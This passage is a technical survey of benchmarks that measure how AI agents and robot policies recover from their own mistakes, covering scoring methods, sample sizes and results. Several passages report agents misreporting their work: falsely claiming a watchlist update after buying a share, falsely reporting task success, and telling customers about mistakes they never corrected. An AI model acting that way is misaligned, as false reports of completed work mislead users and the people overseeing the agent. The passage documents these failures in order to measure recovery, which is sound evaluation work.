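If one agent starts with a slightly misplaced cup and another with a smashed one, their scores aren't comparable. So the tester needs a checkpoint that restores the same environment and, for a language model, the same transcript. AndroidFlux used saved phone states, and Zhuang and colleagues started both sides of their rewinding comparison from identical copies of the failed run.

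The restoration is worth verifying. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) rebuilds each state of a simulated shop's back office by replaying the agent's earlier actions, and requires every observation to match the original byte for byte. Physical states are harder to reproduce exactly, so RoboRecover accepts a replay if the gripper and objects end up within 2 mm of their recorded positions and the camera images are nearly identical.

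Restarting an agent can rescue a run without any other help, because a model's outputs are partly random and a second attempt may go better. *MASIF* (2026) found that replaying failed runs without repairing anything rescued 42.1% of them in one multi-agent system that solved mathematics problems. A test of a recovery method therefore needs to continue each run twice from the same state, once with the method and once without it. *Sentry* (2026) split 200 runs this way. Agents recovered in 33.5% of the branches without help and 60.5% of those with it, so the help raised the recovery rate by 27 percentage points.

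ReplayRCA builds the same comparison into its score. Another model proposes one replacement action for a failed run, and the original agent continues from there five times. It also continues five times after its original action. The score is

success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action.

If the agent finishes in four out of five runs with the new action and one out of five with the old one, the new action raises the completion rate by 60 percentage points.

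### Separating recovery from competence

An agent that can't do a task in the first place will also fail it after a fault, which reveals nothing about recovery. UndoBench deals with this by running each task twice with the same random seed, once cleanly and once with a fault. For pair i, let Cᵢ be 1 if the clean run succeeds and 0 if not, and let Fᵢ be the same for the run with the fault. Over N pairs,

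clean success = ΣCᵢ / N

raw success with a fault = ΣFᵢ / N

conditional recovery = ΣCᵢFᵢ / ΣCᵢ.

Conditional recovery counts only tasks that the agent can do when nothing goes wrong. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks, and neither ever solves a task with a fault that it failed cleanly:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved cleanly | 90 | 60 |
| Solved both cleanly and with a fault | 60 | 48 |
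| Raw success with a fault | 60% | 48% |
| Conditional recovery | 67% | 80% |

Agent A is the better choice for immediate deployment because it finishes more tasks even when faults occur. Agent B recovers more often from faults in tasks it can otherwise complete, so A's builder has more to gain from recovery training.

But the 67% and 80% cover different tasks. Suppose A can do all of B's 60 tasks and 30 harder ones. If A recovers on 50 of the shared tasks and 10 of the harder ones, its recovery rate on the shared tasks is 83%, slightly higher than B's 80%. A tester should therefore also compare agents on the tasks that both can do.

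In UndoBench's main experiment, two small Llama models succeeded in 83.54% of clean runs and 39.03% of runs with a lost reply. Their conditional recovery was 46.72%. Most of the drop therefore came from the lost reply, not from tasks the models couldn't do.

Even conditional recovery depends on the tools as well as the model. With the two commercial models, the software attached idempotency keys to requests, but only some services recognized them. When the researchers made every service recognize the keys, conditional recovery rose from 33.20% to 97.24%. A test meant to compare models should therefore keep the tools fixed, and one meant to help choose a product should use the tools the model will have in practice.

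### Scoring the way back

A recovery that takes one step is usually better than one that takes ten. GraceBench measures this with a map of each app, in which the points are screens and the links are the actions that lead between them. For each task, the researchers mark the part of the map that contains the valid routes. A deviation begins when the agent leaves that part, and a recovery is a return to it. Over N deviations,

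recovery success rate = number of recoveries / N

average recovery latency = average number of steps from leaving to returning, over successful recoveries

recovery ability = (1/N) Σ cᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 divided by the number of steps for a successful recovery, and 0 for a failed one.

Suppose an agent deviates four times, returning after one, two and four steps in three cases and never returning in the other. Its recovery success rate is 75%, and its average latency over the three returns is 2.3 steps. Its recovery ability is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0)/4, or 0.44. A two-step return counts half as much as a one-step return, which is a severe penalty if the agent spent the extra step checking its work.

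On GraceBench, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest task success of the eleven models, at 63.9%, and the lowest recovery ability. With detailed instructions, its recovery ability was 0.45, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.70 but finished only 33.7% of the tasks. With short instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol was last by only 0.004. These scores don't prove that it is bad at recovering, because GraceBench scores recovery only on runs that deviate. GPT-5.6 Sol deviated less often than most models, so its few deviations may have come at harder points. Restarting both models from the same off-course screens would show which one recovers better.

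An agent can also return to a valid screen without repairing the damage it caused. The GraceBench tasks avoid payments, orders and account changes, so a mistake rarely leaves much to repair.

### A claimed law of recovery

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, combine success and cost in one number, the efficiency score:

ES = RR / (1 + λC).

RR is the share of runs that succeed, C is the average token use as a fraction of the highest observed, and λ, set to 0.5, determines how much token use matters. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time with C = 0.4 scores 0.9/1.2 = 0.75.

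The choice of λ, the weight on cost, can decide which agent scores higher. With λ = 0.5, an agent with 90% success and a cost of 0.8 scores 0.64, while one with 75% success and a cost of 0.1 scores 0.71. With λ = 0.1, the first agent scores 0.83 and the second scores 0.74. A tester should therefore fix λ before seeing the results.

Their second measure is expected recovery regret, the extra loss from using recovery policy π instead of the best possible one, π\*:

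ERR(π) = L(π) − L(π\*).

The loss L adds up unresolved tool failures and token costs over a run, and multiplies each step's loss by another factor of γ = 0.9 so that later steps count less. Nobody knows the best possible policy, so the researchers substitute the best of those they tested. They then claim a law that connects the two measures:

ERR ≈ (1 − ES) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, an efficiency score of 0.75 predicts a regret of 2.5. Across five recovery methods, predicted regret was within 5% of measured regret. The weakest method had a predicted regret of 6.88 and a measured regret of 7.17, while the strongest had 1.86 and 1.87.

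The agreement is suspiciously good. If regret is the gap to the best policy tested, the best policy must have zero regret, yet even the strongest method in the comparison has positive regret. The derivation also absorbs an unknown constant and assumes that loss rises linearly as the efficiency score falls, so at most it supports a linear relationship, not the slope of 10 that the predictions use. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu acknowledge that using the same reference policy throughout may explain part of the close fit, and they haven't tried a different one. All their models had between 8 and 32 billion parameters.

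The efficiency score is still a reasonable summary if testers also report success and cost. But until someone resolves the contradiction about the best policy, the law is a poor basis for predicting unmeasured losses.

### How late a repair still works

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) describes a way to distinguish failed runs that are beyond repair halfway through from those that remain repairable to the end. It uses τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and each task comes with a list of correct database changes.

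1. Software restores the original database and replays the first few actions of a failed run.
2. It applies the correct changes that remain and checks whether the database reaches the required state.
3. It repeats this with more and more of the failed run.
4. The point of no return is the first action after which the correct changes no longer work.

Only 66 of 596 failed runs had a point of no return. In the other 530, the known repair would still have worked after the agent's last action, so the agent had usually just stopped too early. The share of failed runs with a point of no return was 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for shop tasks. In a smaller set of runs that had one, it came 42% of the way through on average. For a coding agent, it came at about 60%, although the paper gives conflicting figures for how many coding runs had one.

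The researchers also checked whether replaying a complete run gave the same verdict as the original test, as it should. For the airline tasks in a newer version of τ-bench, it did so in only 80 of 100 runs, so they left those tasks out.

The method can classify a run as lost too early, because it tries only one list of changes. If the support agent edits account 4127 instead of 4172, the list covers only account 4172, so applying it can't undo the wrong edit and the database never matches the required state. The replay would put the point of no return at that edit, although the agent could easily restore the old address. A test of recovery should add such restoring actions to the list.

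The replay can also overstate a particular agent's chance of recovering. It shows that the task was still possible, but not that the agent would have finished it. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) argues that the best repair depends on who carries out the rest of the run.

With those corrections, a tester can use the point of no return to decide what to score. Up to that point, the tester should score whether the agent gets back to the task, and afterwards whether it limits the damage and reports what it can't fix.

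### Disturbing a robot in the middle of a task

A robot test can create an off-course state by moving something. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) lists four such disturbances:

- The tester moves a roll of tape while the arm is reaching for it.
- A container disappears just as the gripper touches it, so the robot has to choose another.
- An item drops onto the empty plate where the robot was about to put a doll.
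- A bowl moves after the robot has let go of the doll, which should end up inside it.

The third is a particularly good test because the correct goal changes halfway through. The instruction says to use a bowl if no plate is empty, so a robot that carries on with its old plan will fail.

RoboRecover tests recovery on a larger scale, with 2,000 simulated off-course situations. Some come from policies' own failures. In others, software adds a random shift to the arm's movements during the first 150 steps, or a person steers the robot into trouble by remote control. On LIBERO, a standard set of tabletop tasks, the policy UnifoLM succeeded 98.83% of the time from a normal start but only 48.00% from the off-course situations. Another policy, π0.5, fell from 94.17% to 64.40%, so the ranking of the two reversed.

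*RePO-VLA* (2026) introduces *FRBench*, a test that injects errors while a two-armed robot is grasping or lifting. It scores recovery only after confirming that the robot is in a bad state, so a policy can't get credit by avoiding the error. The best policy recovered 37.0% of the time on average.

Recovery rates also depend on the type of disturbance. *LIBERO-RECOVER* sorts 2,178 failures into four levels by the recovery they require: repeating a missed grasp, adapting to an object that has moved slightly, restoring an object the robot has knocked out of place, and clearing an obstruction. On one group of tasks, the policy OpenVLA-OFT recovered from 40.8% of first-level failures and 8.6% of fourth-level ones. Its overall recovery rate on those tasks was 15.6%, compared with 97.6% success from a normal start. A single average would depend heavily on how many missed grasps the tester included.

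These results come from simulation, where every policy can get exactly the same push. *DynamicVLA* (2026) reports 26.5% success under simulated disturbances, but its researchers left disturbances out of their real-robot tests because they couldn't reproduce the force and contact reliably for each method. Displacing an object to a marked spot is easier to repeat than pushing it by hand. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) similarly displaces an object in its real-robot tests, keeping it visible and within reach so that recovery remains possible.

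### Runs in which nothing is wrong

If every test begins with a mistake, an agent can score well by always assuming that it has made one. Some test runs should therefore contain no error, as in AndroidFlux.

In one version of ReplayRCA, a supervising model watches a run and may replace one action before it takes effect. This version mixes 25 runs that were going to succeed with 62 that were going to fail, and subtracts 5 points for each intervention. A needless but harmless intervention therefore scores −5, and one that ruins a good run scores much worse.

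The successful runs used as controls have to look like the failed runs. In ReplayRCA, 18 of the 25 successful runs came from one strong model that produced none of the failures, so a supervisor might recognize that model's style instead of judging its work. Taking both kinds of run from the same agents avoids this. The test also needs enough controls, because a supervisor that raises no false alarms in 25 runs could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 11%.

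A test should also include minor faults that don't justify giving up. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a coding agent's tool failed for two calls and then worked again. The file editor was the first tool to fail in 24 runs, and in ten of those the agent handed the problem to a person even though it could still have made the repair.

### How many trials a ten-point difference needs

Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two recovery rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level. If the trials are independent, each agent needs about

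n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

| True recovery rates | Trials per agent |
|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 70% and 80% | 291 |
| 80% and 90% | 197 |

Only trials that test recovery count, so an agent that solves 60% of its tasks cleanly needs about 640 pairs of runs to produce 385 usable trials. If the tester instead waits for the agent's own errors, and they occur in one run out of five, getting the same number of usable trials takes about 1,900 runs. Agents A and B haven't had enough trials by this standard, and the 95% interval for their 13-point difference, about −1 to 27 points, includes zero.

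Starting two agents from the same checkpoints reduces the number of checkpoints needed to compare them, because some are easy for both agents and some are hard for both. If only the first agent recovers at 20% of checkpoints and only the second recovers at another 10%, about 230 checkpoints are enough.

Repeating the same few tasks helps much less than it seems to. With m runs of each task, n runs are worth only about

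n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones, where ρ measures how alike the results on one task are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.3, then 20 runs of each of 20 tasks make 400 runs but are worth only about 60.

A tester with a fixed budget should usually run more tasks and repeat each one only a few times. In UndoBench, idempotency keys raised conditional recovery by 10.72 points over simple retries. There were 960 pairs of runs for each method, but they covered only twelve tasks, and the 95% interval ran from 0 to 24 points. ReplayRCA compared 13 models using 62 failed runs, and none of the 78 pairwise differences remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

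## How well current agents recover in tests

By late 2026, several tests had measured recovery directly, and the scores were low. In the most detailed, *SecondChance* (November 2026), the best model fully recovered from 16% of mistakes without help and from 27% with a repair plan.

### One mistake, four levels of help

SecondChance takes its mistakes from three existing sets of simulated tasks. In τ²-bench, an agent serves customers of a phone company or a bank. In BFCL, it carries out a scripted series of requests, such as trading shares. In AppWorld, it works across a person's apps. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, made 4,568 attempts at these tasks. Software flagged changes to the data that departed from a reference solution, and the researchers selected 129 mistakes without looking at how any model later recovered from them.

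In one of these checkpoints, an agent has switched on roaming for the wrong phone line. The tool reported success, so nothing in its reply suggests a mistake. A model takes over at that moment with one of four levels of help, each adding to the one before:

| Level of help | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Unaided | The conversation so far |
| Notified | One sentence saying that an earlier action was a mistake |
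| Localized | The roaming command and its place in the conversation |
| Plan-assisted | What the command changed, a tested way to undo it, and when to involve the customer |

To recover completely, the model has to correct the mistake, leave other protected data intact and finish the original task. If there is a customer, it also has to achieve what the customer wanted, follow the company's policy, make no false claims and tell the customer about the mistake, either before or after the repair. In the roaming case, GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, needed 14 calls to fix and report the mistake when it knew where the mistake was. When it had a plan, it asked the customer first and needed 18 calls.

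The researchers ran ten open-weight models on all 129 checkpoints. They ran GPT-6.1-sol and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on the 75 that don't come from AppWorld. Each model ran once on each of its checkpoints at each of four levels of help, for a total of 5,760 runs.

### Mistakes that nobody can fix

A low score means little if the mistakes can't be corrected, so before testing any model, the researchers labelled each mistake as correctable, uncorrectable or unknown. For 57 checkpoints, they corrected the mistake using a sequence of permitted actions. For 15, they proved from the environment's code that no available action could correct it. The remaining 57 are labelled unknown, because failing to find a fix doesn't prove that none exists.

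In one of the proofs, a user asked an agent to add Zeta Corp's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist function at that point, so it bought a share and said it had updated the watchlist. The trading system can cancel an order but can't remove it from the records, and the reference solution requires records with no such order. A cancelled order therefore still counts as an uncorrected mistake, although a real customer would probably accept a cancellation and an honest explanation. "Unfixable" here means that the data can't return to the required state. The agent may still be able to take a useful compensating action, but the main score gives no credit for it.

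The labels matched the results reasonably well. No run corrected a mistake labeled unfixable, and models corrected only four of the 57 labeled unknown.

### A warning changes little

The table shows how often runs ended with the mistake corrected, and how often they met every requirement for complete recovery.

| Level of help | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete | All models: corrected | All models: complete |
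|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Notified | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Localized | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Plan-assisted | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

For most models, being told that they had made a mistake, or even which action was wrong, made almost no difference. In τ²-bench, every model except GPT-6.1-sol corrected nothing until it had a plan. GPT-6.1-sol's complete recoveries there rose from 8 to 9, 11 and 13 out of 38 with each extra piece of information. This rise isn't visible in the table because the model's BFCL recoveries fell from 4 to 2 to 1 before a plan raised them to 7. These counts are too small to show that telling a model which action was wrong makes recovery less likely.

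GPT-6.1-sol's percentages include 15 mistakes that can't be fixed and 23 that may or may not be fixable. The 37 mistakes with a known fix are a fairer measure of its ability. On those, it completed 32% of recoveries without a plan and 54% with one, so it still failed nearly half of them when given instructions known to work. With a plan, six of the twelve models completed fewer than 10% of recoveries on the same 37 mistakes.

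The models also differ in how many calls they needed for each complete recovery with a plan. Counting failed attempts, GPT-6.1-sol needed 21 and Llama-3.3-70B needed 415, because Llama so rarely succeeded.

### Finished tasks and unrepaired damage

In AppWorld, 84 runs passed the original task-success test, but 40 of them left the mistake in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten of the τ²-bench mistakes but never achieved what the customer had asked for. Other models talked about repairs without making them. On the fixable τ²-bench mistakes, gpt-oss-20b told the customer about the mistake in 61% of its runs with a plan but corrected none. In about a quarter of its runs across all levels of help, it left the mistake uncorrected and made further changes to the affected record, such as switching on roaming for the wrong line again.

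Models sometimes undo repairs. In BFCL, the model corrected the mistake at some point in 84 plan-assisted runs, and later undid the correction in 13 of them. In a separate experiment, software made the repair before the model took over, and the model undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs. A test that stops at the moment of repair would miss these reversals.

For 30 of the BFCL runs, the researchers also traced whether correction was still possible after each step. In 14 runs, it was possible until the end. In nine, they could prove which step made correction impossible, and it was always the mistaken action itself, so only a check before that action could have helped.

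### How much the scores depend on the set-up

Most of the models are open-weight, and both hosted models come from OpenAI. *SecondChance* ran GPT-6.1-sol at low reasoning effort and switched reasoning off for several others. More reasoning might well raise the scores, but the paper can't show by how much. Each model attempted each checkpoint once at each level of help, so GPT-6.1-sol's 16% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 26%, even ignoring similarity between checkpoints.

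Nearly all the runs, including all of GPT-6.1-sol's, begin with another model's history. This makes the comparison between models fair, but a model may treat another model's mistake differently from its own. Every checkpoint contains a mistake, so the scores don't measure how often a model would try to repair something that was fine.

The rule about telling the customer can greatly change the results. In a repeat with three runs on each of the 18 fixable τ²-bench mistakes, GPT-6.1-sol completed 32 of 54 recoveries when it knew where the mistake was. Only two of those would count if the customer had to agree before the repair. When the model had a plan that told it to ask first, the stricter rule lowered the count only from 44 to 43. A company that wants its agent to ask before making a repair should therefore explicitly tell it to.

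### Three tests that start differently

Three other tests create the bad situation differently. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns agents to their own failed runs on a desktop computer. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) pushes an agent off course midway through a run that had succeeded. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) studies agents that make several tool calls at once.

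| Test | What the agent inherits | What earns a high score | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | One of 2,250 states from failed runs, with no warning | Finishing the whole task | 25.5% (GPT 5.5) |
| Bang and colleagues | A desktop that a copy of the same model has deliberately disturbed | Returning to the earlier state | 27.0% without being told to go back (Claude Sonnet 4.6); higher with instructions |
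| Guan and colleagues | One of 10,626 flawed plans or tool results | A correct diagnosis and an economical new plan | 69.2 out of 100 (Claude Opus 4.6) |

These numbers measure different things, so ParaRecover's 69 doesn't mean that recovery is easier with parallel tools.

### Desktop mistakes that surface late

In one of the CUA-Recovery tasks, a user asked for his usual order from Sweetgreen, a salad chain. An agent running Kimi-K3 failed to open the order history at step 3 but carried on, and at step 43 it falsely reported success. The median delay before a mistake became visible was 17 steps, and mistakes often became visible only at the end of the run. Planning and perception errors, such as misreading a quantity, made up 57% of the original mistakes, while execution errors, such as faulty clicks, made up 19%.

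Hu and colleagues let six agents resume at up to six points, from just after the mistake to 25 steps later, and checked whether the agent's reasoning showed any awareness of a problem. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate, 44.0%, when it resumed five steps after the mistake, but it completed no tasks from that point. Kimi-K3 detected at most 18.5% of its own mistakes, although it could finish 66.9% of the simpler tasks from which the researchers had built the test.

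Averaged over the agents, runs in which the agent showed awareness of the mistake succeeded 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the other runs. The researchers conclude that recognizing a mistake rarely leads to recovery, because agents often identify a problem and then leave the data unchanged or repair only part of the damage. The small gap is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the awareness score covers only the first three pieces of reasoning after the takeover, so an agent that noticed the mistake later counts as unaware. The two groups of runs may also differ in difficulty.

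The paper's headline figure, a maximum completion score of 25.5%, also conflicts with its definition. The paper defines the score as success in at least one of three runs, but it reports an agent that passed more than 31% of its individual runs. An agent's rate of success in at least one of three runs can't be lower than its success rate across individual runs. The published score probably counts only the cases an agent solved all three times, which would make 25.5% a measure of reliability rather than of the best an agent can do.

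The difference between clean tasks and recovery arises partly because the recovery test typically chains three of the simpler tasks together. GPT 5.5 finished 85% of the simpler tasks. An agent with an 85% chance on each would finish all three only 61% of the time, even if nothing had gone wrong beforehand.

### Going back or carrying on

Bang and colleagues start with a successful run and pick a step in it for the agent to return to. A copy of the same model then deliberately makes a mistake. The agent takes over, and the researchers later replay the rest of the original actions from the state it reaches. Recovery counts only if these actions still finish the task and the screen looks almost identical to the earlier one. The replay can catch hidden damage that a screenshot would miss, such as a changed settings file.

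Without special instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 27.0% of the time when it had two steps and 6.4% when it had ten. It probably used the extra steps to continue the task, which took it away from the state it was supposed to restore. An agent that finds a good way forward without restoring that state fails this test, so the score is a better measure of how often agents go back than of how well they recover.

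When the researchers told agents to return to the earlier state and showed them a picture of it, success rose by 17.9 points on average. So the agents had some ability to go back that they weren't using. The gain was much smaller for two models that had been trained extensively on computer tasks. The researchers suspect that training only on forward progress weakens the ability to go back. This fits the general problem with good examples, but two models are too few to establish it.

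Going back imperfectly can cause new problems. In one case, a terminal window covered the font menu after the attempted recovery, and the agent scrolled as though the menu were still open. When the researchers added recovery attempts to ordinary tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while the score of EvoCUA-32B, the worst at going back, fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. These changes are about the size of the variation between runs, so they show little except that there was no large benefit.

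### Mistakes in parallel tool calls

An agent planning a trip can look up flights and hotels at the same time, but it needs both prices to calculate the total. If the flight search fails, the agent has to repeat only that search and wait for the result before calculating the total. ParaRecover represents such plans as graphs, with arrows showing which steps depend on others.

Some of its flawed plans come from real runs. Guan and colleagues created the rest by inserting one or more of 14 kinds of error, such as a missing dependency or a wrong argument. At the easier level, only the latest round has an error. At the harder level, errors have spread from earlier rounds or several occur together. The agent explains what went wrong and writes a new plan. Another language model scores the plan's structure, the diagnosis and most of the replanning.

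Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall scores, 69.2 on the easier level and 66.9 on the harder one. Replanning was the weakest part for every model. On the easier level, Opus 4.6 scored 78.9 for diagnosis and 55.2 for replanning. The gap was wider for GPT-5.2, which scored 81.8 and 41.2. For the two models the researchers analyzed by error type, unnecessary tool calls were the hardest errors to diagnose because they waste effort without producing an error message.

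The agents still finished about 89% to 95% of the tasks. The replanning score drops for needless changes and extra rounds, so a low score often means the recovery was wasteful rather than unsuccessful. A language model simulates the tools and the task causes no lasting damage, so trying again is much safer than it would be with payments.

### Why ordinary runs look better

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, found a much higher rate of recovery. They identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs on desktop and web tasks. The agents resolved 725 of the errors (52%) without outside help, often within a few steps. In one run, an agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of an airline's departure field, noticed at the next step and soon reopened the airline's site.

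That finding doesn't contradict the low scores, because the tests contain different errors. Hu and Li's team looked only at failed runs and defined the original mistake as one the agent never undid, which excluded every error an agent dealt with by itself. SecondChance includes only errors that changed stored data, which many slips on a screen don't do. Duan and colleagues included small, visible errors that agents handle well. Estimating how often deployed agents recover would require the natural mix of errors, but a test of dangerous failures needs silent errors.

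### Noticing, repairing or finishing

In all four tests, an agent's skill at tasks is a poor guide to how well it recovers. An earlier test, *Recovery-Bench*, had a similar result, in which GPT-5 did relatively badly on fresh command-line tasks but improved markedly when it took over failed runs. The tests also consistently show that agents struggle most with errors that have no obvious signs. It is less clear which part of recovery limits agents.

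SecondChance has the best evidence on how well current agents recover, from an experiment with ten open-weight models and 18 fixable BFCL mistakes. The researchers compared unaided runs with three stronger forms of help, and looked up how often the same models finished the same tasks from a clean start.

| What the model starts with | Mistake corrected, out of 180 | Task finished, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
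| The mistake, without help | 4 | 3 |
| The mistake and a repair plan | 48 | 27 |
| The mistake and the exact repair commands | 74 | 33 |
| A mistake that software has already repaired | 163 | 83 |
| A clean start | Not applicable | 64 |

The models' trouble went beyond noticing mistakes, since a warning wasn't enough to fix it. Giving them the exact repair commands led to 74 corrections, when it should have led to nearly 180 if working out a repair were their only difficulty. Most of the time, the mistake was still there at the end. The models also had trouble finishing, and completed fewer than half of the tasks even after software had made the repair. But they failed most of these tasks from a clean start too, so much of that shortfall comes from their poor ability at the tasks themselves.

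GPT-6.1-sol shows a different pattern of failures, which varies with the task. In 54 runs without a plan on the fixable τ²-bench mistakes, it told the customer about the mistake in 40, corrected it in 34 and recovered completely in 28. Its most common failure there was never acknowledging the mistake, even though two-thirds of those runs included a warning. In BFCL it had more trouble finishing the recovery. With a plan, it corrected 16 mistakes but completed only 7 recoveries.

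The other tests give some support to the view that repair is harder than diagnosis. The models tested in ParaRecover diagnosed errors better than they replanned, and the desktop agents often recognized a problem without fixing it. When Hu and Li's team trained a Qwen3.5 model on examples of recovery, its awareness of mistakes rose from 19.9% to 35.2%, but its complete recoveries rose only from 0.2% to 1.9%.

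So a warning alone is unlikely to be enough for most agents to recover. When a monitor detects that roaming is on for the wrong phone line, it should give the agent a description of what changed and the command that reverses it, and the harness should then check that the line is back as it was. A builder can find where an agent gets stuck by replaying twenty or thirty of its mistakes with each level of help, from a warning alone to the exact commands. If the agent recovers after just a warning, it needs better error detection. If it fails even with the exact commands, the harness should make the repair.
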